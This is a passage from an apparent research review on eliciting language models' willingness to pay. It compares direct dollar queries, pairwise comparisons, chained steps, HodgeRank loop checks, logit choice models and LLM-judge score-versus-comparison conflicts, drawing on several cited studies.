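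Suppose a program compares a half-star hotel room at $1,000 a night with a five-star room at $100. The values that follow are invented. The item queries give a user WTP of $50 for the half-star room and $400 for the five-star one, so the five-star offer is better by (400 − 100) − (50 − 1,000) = $1,250. If the offer-pair query gives only $950, the residual is −$300, and its size is 55% of the mean price. The five-star room is still better by a wide margin under both forms.

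Most of the hotel gap comes from the listed prices, which both forms of question use in the same way. Any two hotel offers with different prices are at least $450 apart on price alone. This probably makes many hotel choices lopsided, though that is an inference because Ford and colleagues don't report the gap for each pair.

Results for individual models fit this account. For Qwen, nine of the 12 hotel residuals are large by the quarter-of-price criterion, yet only one choice reverses. For GPT-5.5, all 18 flight residuals have intervals that exclude zero, but again only one choice reverses. For GPT-OSS on apartments, only six of 18 intervals exclude zero, but two of those six comparisons are reversals. So both the number of disagreements and their average size predict poorly how many choices will change. A tester would also need to know how close the options are in the program's intended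 application.

The audit can't supply that information. If a traveller has already filtered flights by departure time and price, most of the remaining options may be close, and a small residual could change many bookings. With a mixed list, it might change very few. Supported reversals occurred in 6.6% of comparisons (19 of 288), but that rate applies only to these hand-picked pairs.

### Which form is closer to the user's wishes

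If the user's preferences fit the quasi-linear formula, a nonzero residual shows that at least one of the three averages is off, but it doesn't show which one. In the flight example, any of three $25 errors could produce a residual of −$25: the item query for the faster flight overvalued it, the item query for the slower flight undervalued it, or the offer-pair query understated the faster offer's advantage.

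To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to know what the user would actually pay, which they can't determine from a phrase like "somewhat more." They also can't assume that the answer most forms of the question produce is correct, because those forms can share an error and the form that disagrees may be right.

Sometimes an outsider could tell which form of the question gives the wrong answer without asking the user. Suppose one flight is cheaper and shorter than another on the same airline, and the user cares only about price, duration and airline. A form that leads the model to favour the worse flight then gives the wrong answer. Ford and colleagues don't report whether any of the 19 reversals involve such a pair.

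Ford and colleagues suggest asking people the same questions, but this might not produce a single standard, because people's answers can also depend on how a question is asked. The researchers say their test doesn't assume that people would pass it. They require answers to the two forms of the question to agree because software treats both as measurements of one utility function.

### The same split in scores for text

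Researchers and developers also use language models as judges to grade text, often from other models. A judge can score each answer separately, much as an item query values one flight, or it can pick the better of two answers. No price connects the two results, so nobody can say how many points a preference should correspond to. But the answer with the higher score should at least win the direct comparison.

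The scores a language model gives to single items often disagree with its choices between them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. Strong and weak models wrote the answers, and people verified the reference scores and comparisons. Each judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts differed.

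They count a conflict if the answer with the higher score loses or ties the comparison, or if two answers get equal scores but one wins. Conflicts occurred in 23% to 37% of pairs for the four main judges:

| Judge | Conflicts with ordinary scores | Conflicts with TrustJudge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

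These rates include ties, so they overstate how often a judge prefers the answer it scored lower. If scores were spread evenly and independently over five levels, a fifth of pairs would tie, and each tied pair with a clear winner in the comparison would count as a conflict. The criteria for a supported reversal in dollars are much stricter.

Wang and colleagues blame the coarse scale for many of the conflicts. Two answers of different quality can both get a 3, even though the judge prefers one when comparing them directly. Their method, TrustJudge, calculates an expected score from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4, and another a 95% chance of a 3 and a 5% chance of a 4. Ordinary scoring gives both answers a 3 if it takes the most likely score, but their expected scores are 3.38 and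 3.05, so the first ranks higher. TrustJudge also has the judge score answers on a 100-point scale, then converts the results back to the original scale.

Each change helps by itself. For Llama 3.1 70B, expected scores alone reduce conflicts from 23.3% to 17.1%, the finer scale alone reduces them to 17.9%, and the two together reduce them to 14.9%. (Another part of TrustJudge merges the probabilities from both orders of a comparison. It is meant to reduce circular preferences and ties that contradict each other. In sets of five answers, it cut the share with such a problem from 15.2% to 4.4% for the same judge.)

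Most of the conflicts between scores and comparisons remain, though. In a separate test with three smaller judges and eight kinds of task, the average conflict rate fell only from 23.3% to 20.6%, and on mathematics it rose slightly. The repaired scores aren't clearly more accurate either. On the five-point scale, they were closer than the ordinary scores to the human-verified score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

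A coarse scale also can't explain much of the disagreement in the dollar audit, because the models there could name any amount. Averaging their answers does roughly what an expected score does, since it uses the whole spread of answers instead of only the most likely one. The residuals remain after this averaging.

Where researchers have an outside standard, they can test which form leads to better choices. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that two answers to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time. In a test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 almost always picked one answer when it compared the two directly, which led to substantially better choices than scoring each separately from 0 to 100. This advantage may not carry over to other tasks, since the paper cites evidence that comparisons can amplify a judge's biases. It also comes partly from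 breaking ties, which are less of a problem when a model can name any dollar amount.

Forcing a model to choose between two options can also amplify differences that are weak or don't exist, Yagubyan (2026) concludes in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Two older OpenAI models judged 29 closely matched pairs of answers, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each answer separately 50 times. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges kept picking winners in the direct comparisons. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict.

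The data don't fully support this conclusion. The test that found no significant difference in scores compared all the first answers with all the second answers, so it could miss real differences if the first answer was better on some tasks and the second on others. For half the tasks, at least 94% of the verdicts agreed, far more than chance would produce. The judges may have detected small but real differences that a ten-point score barely records, or they may have had a stable bias. The study is too small to tell which.

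The split also appears when models judge recorded speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), models preferred content-rich answers in 57% to 85% of direct comparisons, but they didn't consistently give those answers higher scores when rating each one separately. For individual recordings, the scores and the comparisons were only weakly related.

### Close pairs and inconsistent verdicts

If small gaps make choices easy to flip, scores and comparisons should disagree more often about similar answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions in two versions. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and in the hard version, one model wrote all six. They had each judge score every answer twice, then checked whether the answer with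 the higher average score also won the direct comparison.

For GPT-5-Chat, the most consistent of the 13 judges, this happened in 77.7% of the easy pairs and 41.5% of the hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 68.5% to 32.5%. All the judges did worse on the hard set. Ties may account for part of the drop, since similar answers are more likely to get the same score, but the gap explanation predicts this pattern.

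People are also less consistent when the answers are similar. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 of the questions, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures combine the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between people.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, ask how much inconsistency on close pairs matters. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. Each item i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

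P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The stronger item wins 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 95% of the time when the gap is 3. At the smaller gap, a verdict for the weaker item is almost as likely as one for the stronger item, so it is weak evidence about the ranking. At the larger gap, it is strong evidence of an error. Switching a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly the gap.

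The test used six small judge models, 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty, and 200 student essays with human grades. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. All six gave the same verdict in both orders more often when humans had placed the two texts far apart. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini did so for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter.

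Only consistency on distant pairs reliably predicted how well a judge reproduced the human ranking. Its rank correlation with ranking accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself on 78% of all the school-text pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 22%. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. The evidence is limited because the correlations of 0.90 and 0.25 use 12 data points (six judges on two sets of texts), and because Brocai and Becker changed the order of the answers, not the form of the question.

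The point about cost does apply to shopping. In the invented flight example, the faster flight is the better deal by $10 according to the item queries, and the slower one is better by $15 according to the offer-pair query. If the item queries are right, booking the slower flight loses the user $10 of value. If the offer-pair query is right, booking the faster one loses $15. Both losses are smaller than the $25 residual because, in any reversal, the two gaps are on opposite sides of zero and their sizes add up to the residual.

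This limit applies only if one of the two forms matches what the user prefers. If neither does, the loss could be larger, and the choice could be bad even when the two forms agree. Small losses can also add up when a program makes many purchases between close options. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and the items they rank become more alike. For the 19 supported reversals, even the smaller losses are unknown, because Ford and colleagues report the number of reversals but not the dollar estimates on either side.

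## Adding up a chain of small comparisons

An offer-pair query can ask about two offers that have little in common, such as a five-hour Delta flight at $220 and an eight-hour American flight at $520. The model then has to weigh price, duration and airline at once. A designer might instead insert intermediate flights, so that the two flights in each query differ in only one attribute, and then add up the answers.

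Splitting also saves queries. Twenty-one offers form 210 pairs, but a chain through all of them has only 20 steps, and a program can work out any other comparison by adding steps. Small comparisons are also easier for people. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) cite the claim that most people can rank only five to nine options at a time, and say that comparing films in pairs is easier than rating 20 of them.

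All this assumes that the total doesn't depend on which intermediate offers the designer picked.

### When the steps add up

The answers fit a single utility for each offer only if they sum to zero around every closed loop. When they do, a program can assign one offer a utility of zero and assign each other offer the sum of the answers along any path from the first, because every path between the two gives the same sum.

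Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency trading. If changing dollars into euros and then into yen gives the same amount as changing dollars into yen directly, nobody can profit by trading in a circle. (Exchange rates multiply, but their logarithms add, so the condition is the same.)

In the invented flight example, the step from the slower flight x to the middle offer was +$20, the step from there to the faster flight y was −$25, and the direct answer from x to y was −$15. Reversing the direct answer gives +$15 for going from y back to x, so the loop sums to 20 − 25 + 15 = $10. A program that swapped flights at exactly these amounts would pay $20 for the middle offer, accept $25 to take y, and pay $15 to get x back. It would then hold the flight it started with and have $10 less.

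A single chain can't reveal this problem, because 20 steps through 21 offers form no loop. Some set of utilities will fit the answers perfectly, however bad the answers are. Each further comparison among these offers adds one independent loop to check.

If a program compares every pair, it only has to check the triangles, because longer loops sum to zero whenever all the triangles do. When some comparisons are missing, checking the triangles may not be enough. For example, if four offers are compared only around the sides of a square, there are no triangles to check, but the four answers may not sum to zero.

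### Separating a ranking from circular disagreement

Jiang and colleagues' method, now known as HodgeRank, splits a set of pairwise answers into two parts. The first comes from giving each option a score, with the scores chosen to fit the answers best by least squares. The second is the remainder, which is purely circular and gives no information about which option is better overall.

With three offers the split is simple. The method divides the loop's total equally among the three answers and subtracts each share. For the flights, each share is $3.33:

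| Step | Model's answer | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to middle offer | +$20.00 | +$16.67 | +$3.33 |
| Middle offer to y | −$25.00 | −$28.33 | +$3.33 |
| y back to x | +$15.00 | +$11.67 | +$3.33 |
| Sum of the loop | +$10.00 | $0.00 | +$10.00 |

In the consistent part, y is worse than x by $11.67. This is between the direct answer of $15 and the path sum of $5, and is twice as close to the direct answer. That makes sense if all the answers are equally noisy, because the path sum combines the noise of two answers.

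Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also divide it by the fitted difference between two particular options, which gives 3.33/11.67, or 0.29, for flights x and y. If the ratio is above 1, the circular disagreement is larger than the fitted difference, so the order of those two options is doubtful. In a test on Netflix ratings of six films, the only ratios above 1 were 3.6 and 4.1. Both involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order changed with the method of averaging. The other films' places could still be sound, because circular disagreement in one part of a ranking doesn't make the whole ranking unreliable.

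T, the overall error in the dollar audit, also comes from a least-squares fit, but that fit includes the item queries, so it determines the level of the values as well as the differences between them.

When a model only picks a winner, a triangle fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) counted these failures when three small open-weight models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model had the fewest on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's final rankings changed least from one run to the next. A program that tests only for failed triangles or only for instability between runs can therefore miss the other problem.

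Their method also makes it possible to test loops without comparing every pair. If a program compares a random sample of pairs, some triangles will be complete, meaning that all three of their pairs were compared. The share of these that fail is an unbiased estimate of the share overall. With 21 offers and 40% of the pairs, about 85 of the 1,330 triangles would be complete. Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of failing triangles stays roughly constant as the number of items grows, whereas a standard noise model predicts a steep fall. This result is weak evidence about language models, because they drew their smaller sets at random from the full ones, which keeps the expected share constant for any judge.

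### Paths with one intermediate offer

Ford and colleagues tested triangles using dollar amounts. Each of the 48 comparisons has two paths, which gives 96 residuals per model. A residual is the direct answer minus the sum of the answers along one path.

| Model | Interval excludes zero, of 96 | Supported reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 (68.8%) | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 (53.1%) | 1 |
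| GPT-5.5 | 37 (38.5%) | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 (39.6%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (55.2%) | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 (6.2%) | 0 |
| All models | 251 (43.6%) | 7 |

Offer-pair answers agree with one another more often than they agree with answers to item queries. In comparisons with item queries, the interval excluded zero 73.3% of the time, and the residuals were generally larger. The difference is greatest for GPT-5.5, where the interval excluded zero in 83.3% of comparisons with item queries and 38.5% of comparisons among offer-pair answers. Reversals are also rarer among offer-pair answers, at 7 in 576 (1.2%), compared with 19 in 288 (6.6%) for comparisons with item queries.

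Still, for five of the six models, far more paths fail than expected by chance. These failures are harder to justify than a disagreement with item queries, because the steps should add up even if a model treats a high price as a sign of quality.

Qwen's 6.2% is close to the 5% expected from a self-consistent model, but it doesn't show that Qwen's steps add up. Qwen's apartment answers probably have a standard deviation of about $380. A residual computed from three averages of 15 such answers has a standard error of about $170, so about half the time the test would miss a path that is off by $330 a month.

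The sums along the two paths between a pair of offers are both checked against the same direct answer, so one odd direct answer can make both checks fail. Comparing the two sums with each other would show whether the direct answers are the main problem, because neither sum includes them. Ford and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Cutting the path into more steps

In a separate check, Ford and colleagues tested longer chains, using four paths along which only one feature changes. Two paths increase or decrease an apartment's floor area, and the other two increase or decrease a flight's travel time. They divided each path into 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and asked the model about each step 15 times. The table shows the average absolute difference between the path sum and the direct answer, as a percentage of the mean price of the two end offers.

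| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 95% interval at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.7% | 10.3% | 16.5% | 17.1% | 3.2% to 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 12.8% | 3.1% to 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 11.6% | 4.8% to 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.3% | 18.3% | 25.2% | 36.2% | 26.7% to 45.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 5.4% | 12.1% | 10.5% | 0.1% to 20.9% |
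| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.6% | 8.8% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 6.3% to 26.4% |

Every model's error is larger at 8 and 16 steps than at 2. On a $400 fare, GPT-OSS's 16-step error would be about $145.

The intervals are wide because each average covers only four paths, and the paths differ a lot. Llama's interval at eight steps runs from 0.0% to 24.1%, which suggests that about half of its paths had almost no error and the rest had a large error. GPT-OSS and Qwen are the only models whose whole 16-step interval lies above the 2-step interval. Ford and colleagues say the check doesn't establish a general law about path length.

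For five models, the error grows mostly before the eighth step and then levels off. This might mean that the small steps are fairly accurate and the direct answer is wrong. In that case, the sums would settle near one value as the steps got finer, while the direct answer stayed the same. The check can't confirm or rule this out, because it measures error against the direct answer, which may itself be wrong.

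### Could rounding or noise explain the growth?

The calculations here are illustrations and don't come from Ford and colleagues, who don't test either explanation.

Start with rounding. Suppose one flight is worth exactly $48 more than another, the prices are equal, and a model rounds every answer to the nearest $5. Asked directly, it answers $50. The path sums are as follows:

| Steps | True size of each step | Answer per step | Path sum |
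|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $24 | $25 | $50 |
| 4 | $12 | $10 | $40 |
| 8 | $6 | $5 | $40 |
| 16 | $3 | $5 | $80 |

With 16 steps, each answer is off by only $2, but the total is $80 instead of $48. With 32 steps of $1.50, every answer would round to zero, making the sum zero. Rounding can thus produce large errors on long paths, and these errors can rise and fall unevenly, as some of the models' errors do.

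Averaging over calls doesn't remove rounding error if the model rounds the same way every time. But if the correct answer is $3 and the model answers $5 on 60% of calls and $0 on the rest, the average is correct. Anyone with the individual answers could check for rounding by seeing whether the answers to small steps cluster on a few round numbers.

Noise also accumulates. The residual for a path of k steps combines k + 1 averages, one for each step and one for the direct answer. If every answer has the same standard deviation σ, the standard error of the residual is

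SE = σ√[(k + 1)/15]

For a self-consistent model, the average absolute residual is about 0.8 times the residual's standard deviation. It grows by a factor of √(17/3), or about 2.4, when the chain goes from 2 steps to 16, even though the model's average answers are consistent.

Most of the measured increases are larger. The error grows by a factor of 2.0 for GPT-5.5, 2.8 for Gemini, 3.0 for Claude, 4.4 for GPT-OSS and 4.5 for Qwen. Llama's grows by a factor of 21, but only because it starts close to zero. With four paths per model, these factors are too uncertain to rule out noise by themselves.

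The amount of scatter is more informative. If noise alone caused Gemini's two-step error of 4.6%, its individual answers would have a standard deviation of about 13% of the price, or $48 on a typical flight in the main audit. That much scatter would have produced an overall error, T, of about $9 on flights. Gemini's T was $7.70, and the bootstrap test found that noise couldn't explain even that. By the same calculation, noise also fails to explain the apartment results. So unless Gemini's answers were much noisier in the path-length check than in the main audit, its sums differ from its direct answers by more than noise can explain.

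Noise is a plausible explanation for Qwen's error. A standard deviation of $380 on apartments would give an average 16-step error of about 14% of the rent, and the measured error across all four paths was 16.2%.

The assumption of equal scatter may also be wrong. A model's answers might vary less when two flights differ by ten minutes than when they differ by three hours. If the scatter shrank in proportion to the step, the noise in the sum would fall as the number of steps grew, and noise would explain even less of the growth.

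A constant bias fits the results poorly. If a model overstated every answer by the same amount b, the path sum over k steps would be too high by kb and the direct answer by b. The residual would be (k − 1)b in size, so it would be 15 times as large at 16 steps as at 2. Only Llama's residual grows by close to that factor. Rounding remains a possible explanation for all the models, since its effect depends on the exact size of each step.

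### Separate prompts or a single reply

Ford and colleagues put each step in a separate prompt. A program could instead put all the steps in one prompt and request all the answers in one reply. The model would then have its earlier numbers in its context as it wrote the later ones.

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) compares the two arrangements for estimating a mathematical function. No pricing study here compares them. The model is given a few points on an unknown curve and predicts the curve's height at other locations. "Pointwise" querying uses a separate prompt for each location, while "joint" querying has the model list the heights for all the locations in one reply.

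For the main comparison, Lei and Cooper gave six models two known points and told them what kind of curve to expect, such as a bell curve. They collected 50 sets of predictions in each condition. Predictions from a single reply were more consistent with one another but less faithful to the known points. That is, the two known points and a predicted one could less often be joined by a curve of the stated kind. Lei and Cooper attribute the lower faithfulness to errors that carry forward, since each new value depends partly on the values already written.

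The model's predictions also tended to form a coherent curve when it made each one in a separate prompt, without seeing its other answers. So separate prompting alone doesn't necessarily make a model's dollar answers inconsistent.

If the pattern carries over to prices, making all the comparisons in a single reply would probably bring the path sum closer to the direct answer. But the model could be producing that agreement by adjusting later steps to match earlier ones, and a pricing task has no known values that would reveal a mistake.

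Getting all the answers in a single reply also changes how noise adds up. The sum of sixteen independent answers, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of 4σ. If each pair of answers has a correlation of 0.5, because a high first figure pulls up the later ones, the standard deviation of the sum is about 11.7σ. If the later answers compensate for the earlier ones, it can be much smaller than 4σ. A designer can find out how noisy the sum is by repeating the whole list several times and measuring how much the total varies.

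Lei and Cooper also tested whether the arrangement affects decisions. A search program used a model's predictions to choose which points to try next, and the researchers measured how far its best result fell short of the true optimum. On a standard test function, GPT-4o's separate predictions led to better results than its joint ones. When Qwen3.5 397B helped tune the settings of a machine-learning program, separate prompts gave faster progress at first, but after 20 rounds the average shortfalls were almost identical, at 0.0107 for separate prompts and 0.0108 for a single reply.

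## Asking for a number or asking for a choice

Ford and colleagues had the models give a dollar amount in every query. A program can instead use choice queries, in which the model votes yes or no at a stated price or picks one of several offers. A single answer to a choice query doesn't include a valuation, so the program has to estimate one from many answers. This estimate is a choice-derived WTP.

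### From votes to dollars

Suppose an item is worth W dollars to the user and costs t. A model that never made errors would vote yes whenever t was below W. To allow for errors, economists add a random amount to W − t on each vote and assume that the vote is yes when the total is positive. If the random amounts follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) with spread s, the chance of a yes vote is

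Pr(yes | t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(W − t)/s))

Economists usually write α for W/s and β for 1/s, which gives

Pr(yes | t) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

A computer finds the α and β that best fit the votes. The WTP is α/β, because dividing W/s by 1/s leaves W. It is the price at which yes and no are equally likely. For example, if α is 3 and β is 0.002, the WTP is $1,500. The model would vote yes about 88% of the time at $500 and 12% of the time at $2,500.

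The method fails if the model ignores the price. Suppose it votes yes 95% of the time whether the item costs $20 or $3,000. The best fit then has an α of about 2.94 and a β close to zero, so tiny chance variations in β greatly change the WTP. A β of 0.0001 gives a WTP of $29,400, a β of 0.0002 gives $14,700, and a β of −0.0001 gives −$29,400. We can't tell from the votes whether the item is worth far more than $3,000 to the user or the model is ignoring the price.

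When options differ in several features, the usual tool is a multinomial logit. It scores each option by adding a weight for each feature and a weight for each dollar of price, and the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. The willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the price weight, with the sign flipped. In a toothpaste experiment in *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025), fluoride raised the score by 1.647 and each extra dollar lowered it by 0.484. A price increase of 1.647/0.484, or $3.40, would therefore cancel the benefit of fluoride.

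This ratio also needs a sensible price weight. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* reports a WTP only if the price weight is negative and at least two standard errors from zero. Some of the models in the hotel-booking experiment by Reusens and colleagues would fail this test because their price weights were positive. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a positive price weight in a laptop experiment by Brand and colleagues, when the prompt described a customer earning over $150,000. Brand and colleagues still list a WTP of $99.60 per gigabyte of memory for that customer, compared with $19.40 for real people in the same income bracket, but the positive price weight means that the $99.60 can't be interpreted as a price anyone would pay.

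Even a good fit can hide odd behaviour. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) uses the same kind of curve to find how much money a language model requires before it accepts an inconvenience. Some models suddenly turned down offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. A logistic curve is smooth, so it can't reproduce such a sudden drop in acceptance, and the fitted value doesn't show it.

### Six models vote on cleaner rivers

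Alexander and Kling used the yes/no method in their water-quality study. They took the text of a survey that Vossler and colleagues published in 2023, which asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins to vote on clean-up policies. The survey rates water on six levels, from a natural state (Level 1) to extreme degradation (Level 6).

Each of the nine policies pairs one of three improvements with one of three regions. The first improvement raises every area by one level, the second brings every area up to at least Level 3, and the third brings every area up to at least Level 2. The region is the household's own watershed, an equally large watershed elsewhere, or the whole study region, which contains the home and is about 25 times as large as either watershed.

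Each model advised a four-person household earning $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. It could reason freely but had to end with a yes or no vote. Alexander and Kling asked about each policy at ten tax levels and collected ten votes at each level. This gave 16,200 votes across six models, all but two of them readable.

The model is cast as an adviser to make its failures easier to interpret. A person who would pay less for a policy that achieves more may have trouble with the question, but an adviser who recommends paying less for it has made a mistake.

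The main score for WTP is the tax at which yes votes fall below half. This score has a ceiling of $3,000, so if at least half the votes are still yes at that tax, the result shows only that the WTP is higher. Alexander and Kling also fit the logistic curve as a second measure.

The most basic test is whether support falls as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted for a $3,000 tax for either watershed, and GPT-5.6 Terra voted for one 8% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws on the two watersheds, at every tax level. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were in between. They responded to the size of the tax for the distant watershed but voted yes almost regardless of it for the household's own.

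Scope tests check whether models value larger improvements more. Reaching Level 2 everywhere includes everything in reaching Level 3, so it should be worth at least as much. The only violation came from Haiku at the lowest income, and noise could explain it. A distant watershed should be worth less than the household's own, and it was in all 33 comparisons the researchers could score. Most of the failures were the five described earlier, where GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 valued the whole region less than the household's own watershed inside it.

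The logistic estimates make that last result less clear-cut. Only one of the five failures is statistically significant. In that case, Sonnet 4.5's estimates for a household earning $35,000 to reach Level 3 are $919 for the region and $1,620 for the local watershed. Sonnet 5 passed on the main score, but at $75,000 its logistic estimate for reaching Level 3 is also lower for the region ($1,058) than for the local watershed ($1,220), though the gap is within the margin of error. The human survey averages are also lower for the region for all three improvements. For reaching Level 3, they are $207 for the region and $217 for the local watershed. The gaps in the survey are small enough to be noise, but they make it harder to say that people meet a standard the weaker models fail.

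WTP should also rise with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons. But between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the newest models' estimates rose much faster than people's usually do. A 10% higher income raised the models' WTP by roughly 10% to 22% (an income elasticity of 1.0 to 2.2), while studies of people usually find an increase of well under 10%.

A model that always votes yes can pass the scope and income tests by default, or avoid being scored, because its WTP is above $3,000 for every policy. So the later tests are informative only for models that pass the price test. Alexander and Kling have so far always listed "No" before "Yes". If a model tends to vote yes because of the order or the wording, that could explain its flat response to price.

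### The same policies with an open question

In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling used an item query to ask the four older models for the maximum tax for each of the nine policies. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year across the policies, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet in the votes, Haiku supported a $3,000 tax every time and GPT-4o mini nearly every time. If a household should pay at most $1,650 for a policy, its adviser should vote against paying $3,000 for it.

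The household in the open question earned $100,000, and the one in these votes earned $75,000. This difference makes the conflict worse, because a richer household should be willing to pay at least as much.

Reasoning may explain part of the gap. On the open question, Haiku's figures were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before answering as when it gave only a dollar amount, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. Alexander and Kling don't state which version produced the $575 to $1,650 range. If it was the one without reasoning, reasoning might have raised Haiku's highest figure to about $4,600, which would be consistent with voting yes at $3,000. But its lowest figure would be only about $1,600, so the two formats would still conflict for some policies.

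Neither format is clearly right here. Haiku's votes may come from a tendency to approve of clean water, and its dollar figures may come from a guess at what such taxes usually cost. In practice, though, the choice queries make the problem easier to see. A developer can tell from 600 yes votes out of 600 that the model isn't weighing the cost, but would have no reason to doubt a plausible figure like $1,650 on its own.

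The results from the two formats differed most for the two models whose votes didn't depend on the price, so the results might be closer for Sonnet 5 and Terra, which didn't get the open question.

### Three methods with one model

Brand and colleagues made the most direct comparison for shopping. In March 2023, they used three methods to find out how much text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, would pay for fluoride in toothpaste. They did the same for deodorant without aluminum.

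In the first method, the researchers described two tubes of Colgate that differed only in fluoride and asked the model directly how much more the customer would pay for the one that had it. This is close to an offer-pair query, except that neither tube had a listed price. The researchers collected 1,000 answers.

The second method uses choices to draw two demand curves for Colgate toothpaste, one with fluoride and one without. The customer can buy the Colgate, buy a $4 tube of Crest with fluoride, or buy nothing, and the researchers vary the price of the Colgate. The model chose Colgate without fluoride 9% of the time when it cost $3.00, and Colgate with fluoride 9% of the time when it cost $4.19. The difference, $1.19, is the estimated willingness to pay for fluoride.

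The third method is conjoint analysis, a standard market research tool that varies several features at once and fits a multinomial logit to the choices. *Using GPT for Market Research* (Israeli, Brand and Ngwe, 2024) tested Colgate and Crest, each with or without fluoride and at one of three prices, which gives 36 combinations. It collected 300 answers to each, or 10,800 calls, and reports a total cost of $3.

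The human figures in the last row come from a conjoint study by Fong and colleagues.

| Method | Fluoride in toothpaste | No aluminum in deodorant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, median | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Direct question, mean | $1.20 | $1.30 |
| Two demand curves | $1.19 | $1.26 |
| Conjoint analysis | $3.40 | $0.91 |
| Conjoint analysis with people | $3.27 | $1.97 |

For fluoride, conjoint analysis gives a willingness to pay almost three times as high as the direct question does, and very close to the human result. Brand and colleagues concluded that conjoint works best and used it for the rest of their research. The deodorant results don't support this, because conjoint gives the lowest mean of the three methods and the one furthest from the human figure. The human benchmark also comes from a conjoint study, by Fong and colleagues, who might have found a different number if they had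 asked people directly. A close match might therefore partly reflect the shared method.

The demand curves also come from choices, yet they agree with the direct answers to within a few cents, so choices do not always give higher values than direct questions. The two kinds of choice query differ in several ways that might matter, including prices and wording. The conjoint prices ran from $0.99 to $2.99, while the competing tube in the demand curves cost $4. The demand-curve prompt asked which toothpaste the customer bought, "if any", whereas the conjoint prompt first asked whether the customer bought any. Brand and colleagues found that the second phrasing made the model answer much more often that the customer bought nothing.

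Because buying nothing was an option, the conjoint weights also give a value for each whole tube. Colgate with fluoride is valued at $1.75, which is less than the value of its fluoride, and Colgate without fluoride at minus $1.65. Taken literally, the negative value means that the typical simulated customer would refuse a free tube of Colgate without fluoride. This implausible result probably comes from extending the fitted line below the lowest price tested, but a program that used these weights to value whole items would have the same problem.

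Later results suggest that the close match on fluoride was luck. The same conjoint experiment gave $4.42 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers added flavours and let two products of the same brand compete, the figure rose to $8.20 in one study and $9.30 in another, compared with $2.60 and $2.90 from new groups of people. For an invented feature, a laptop with a built-in projector, conjoint analysis gave $1,074 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about $333 with GPT-4o, the latter close to the human estimate.

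In the October 2025 version of their paper, Brand and colleagues still called the willingness-to-pay estimates realistic. In the abstract revised in April 2026, they describe the estimates as often inaccurate and recommend using language models to supplement human studies rather than replace them. The direct comparison of the three methods still covers only one old model and two products.

Direct questions about whole products have a different weakness, which is that the model may repeat listed prices from its training data. Brand and colleagues raised this concern after asking for the most a customer would pay for a particular Surface laptop. The median answer was $1,000, about its market price. A shopping program that subtracts the price from this answer would calculate little or no gain from buying the laptop. The researchers expected this problem to affect product features less, since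 shops rarely list separate prices for features such as fluoride.

### People also answer the two formats differently

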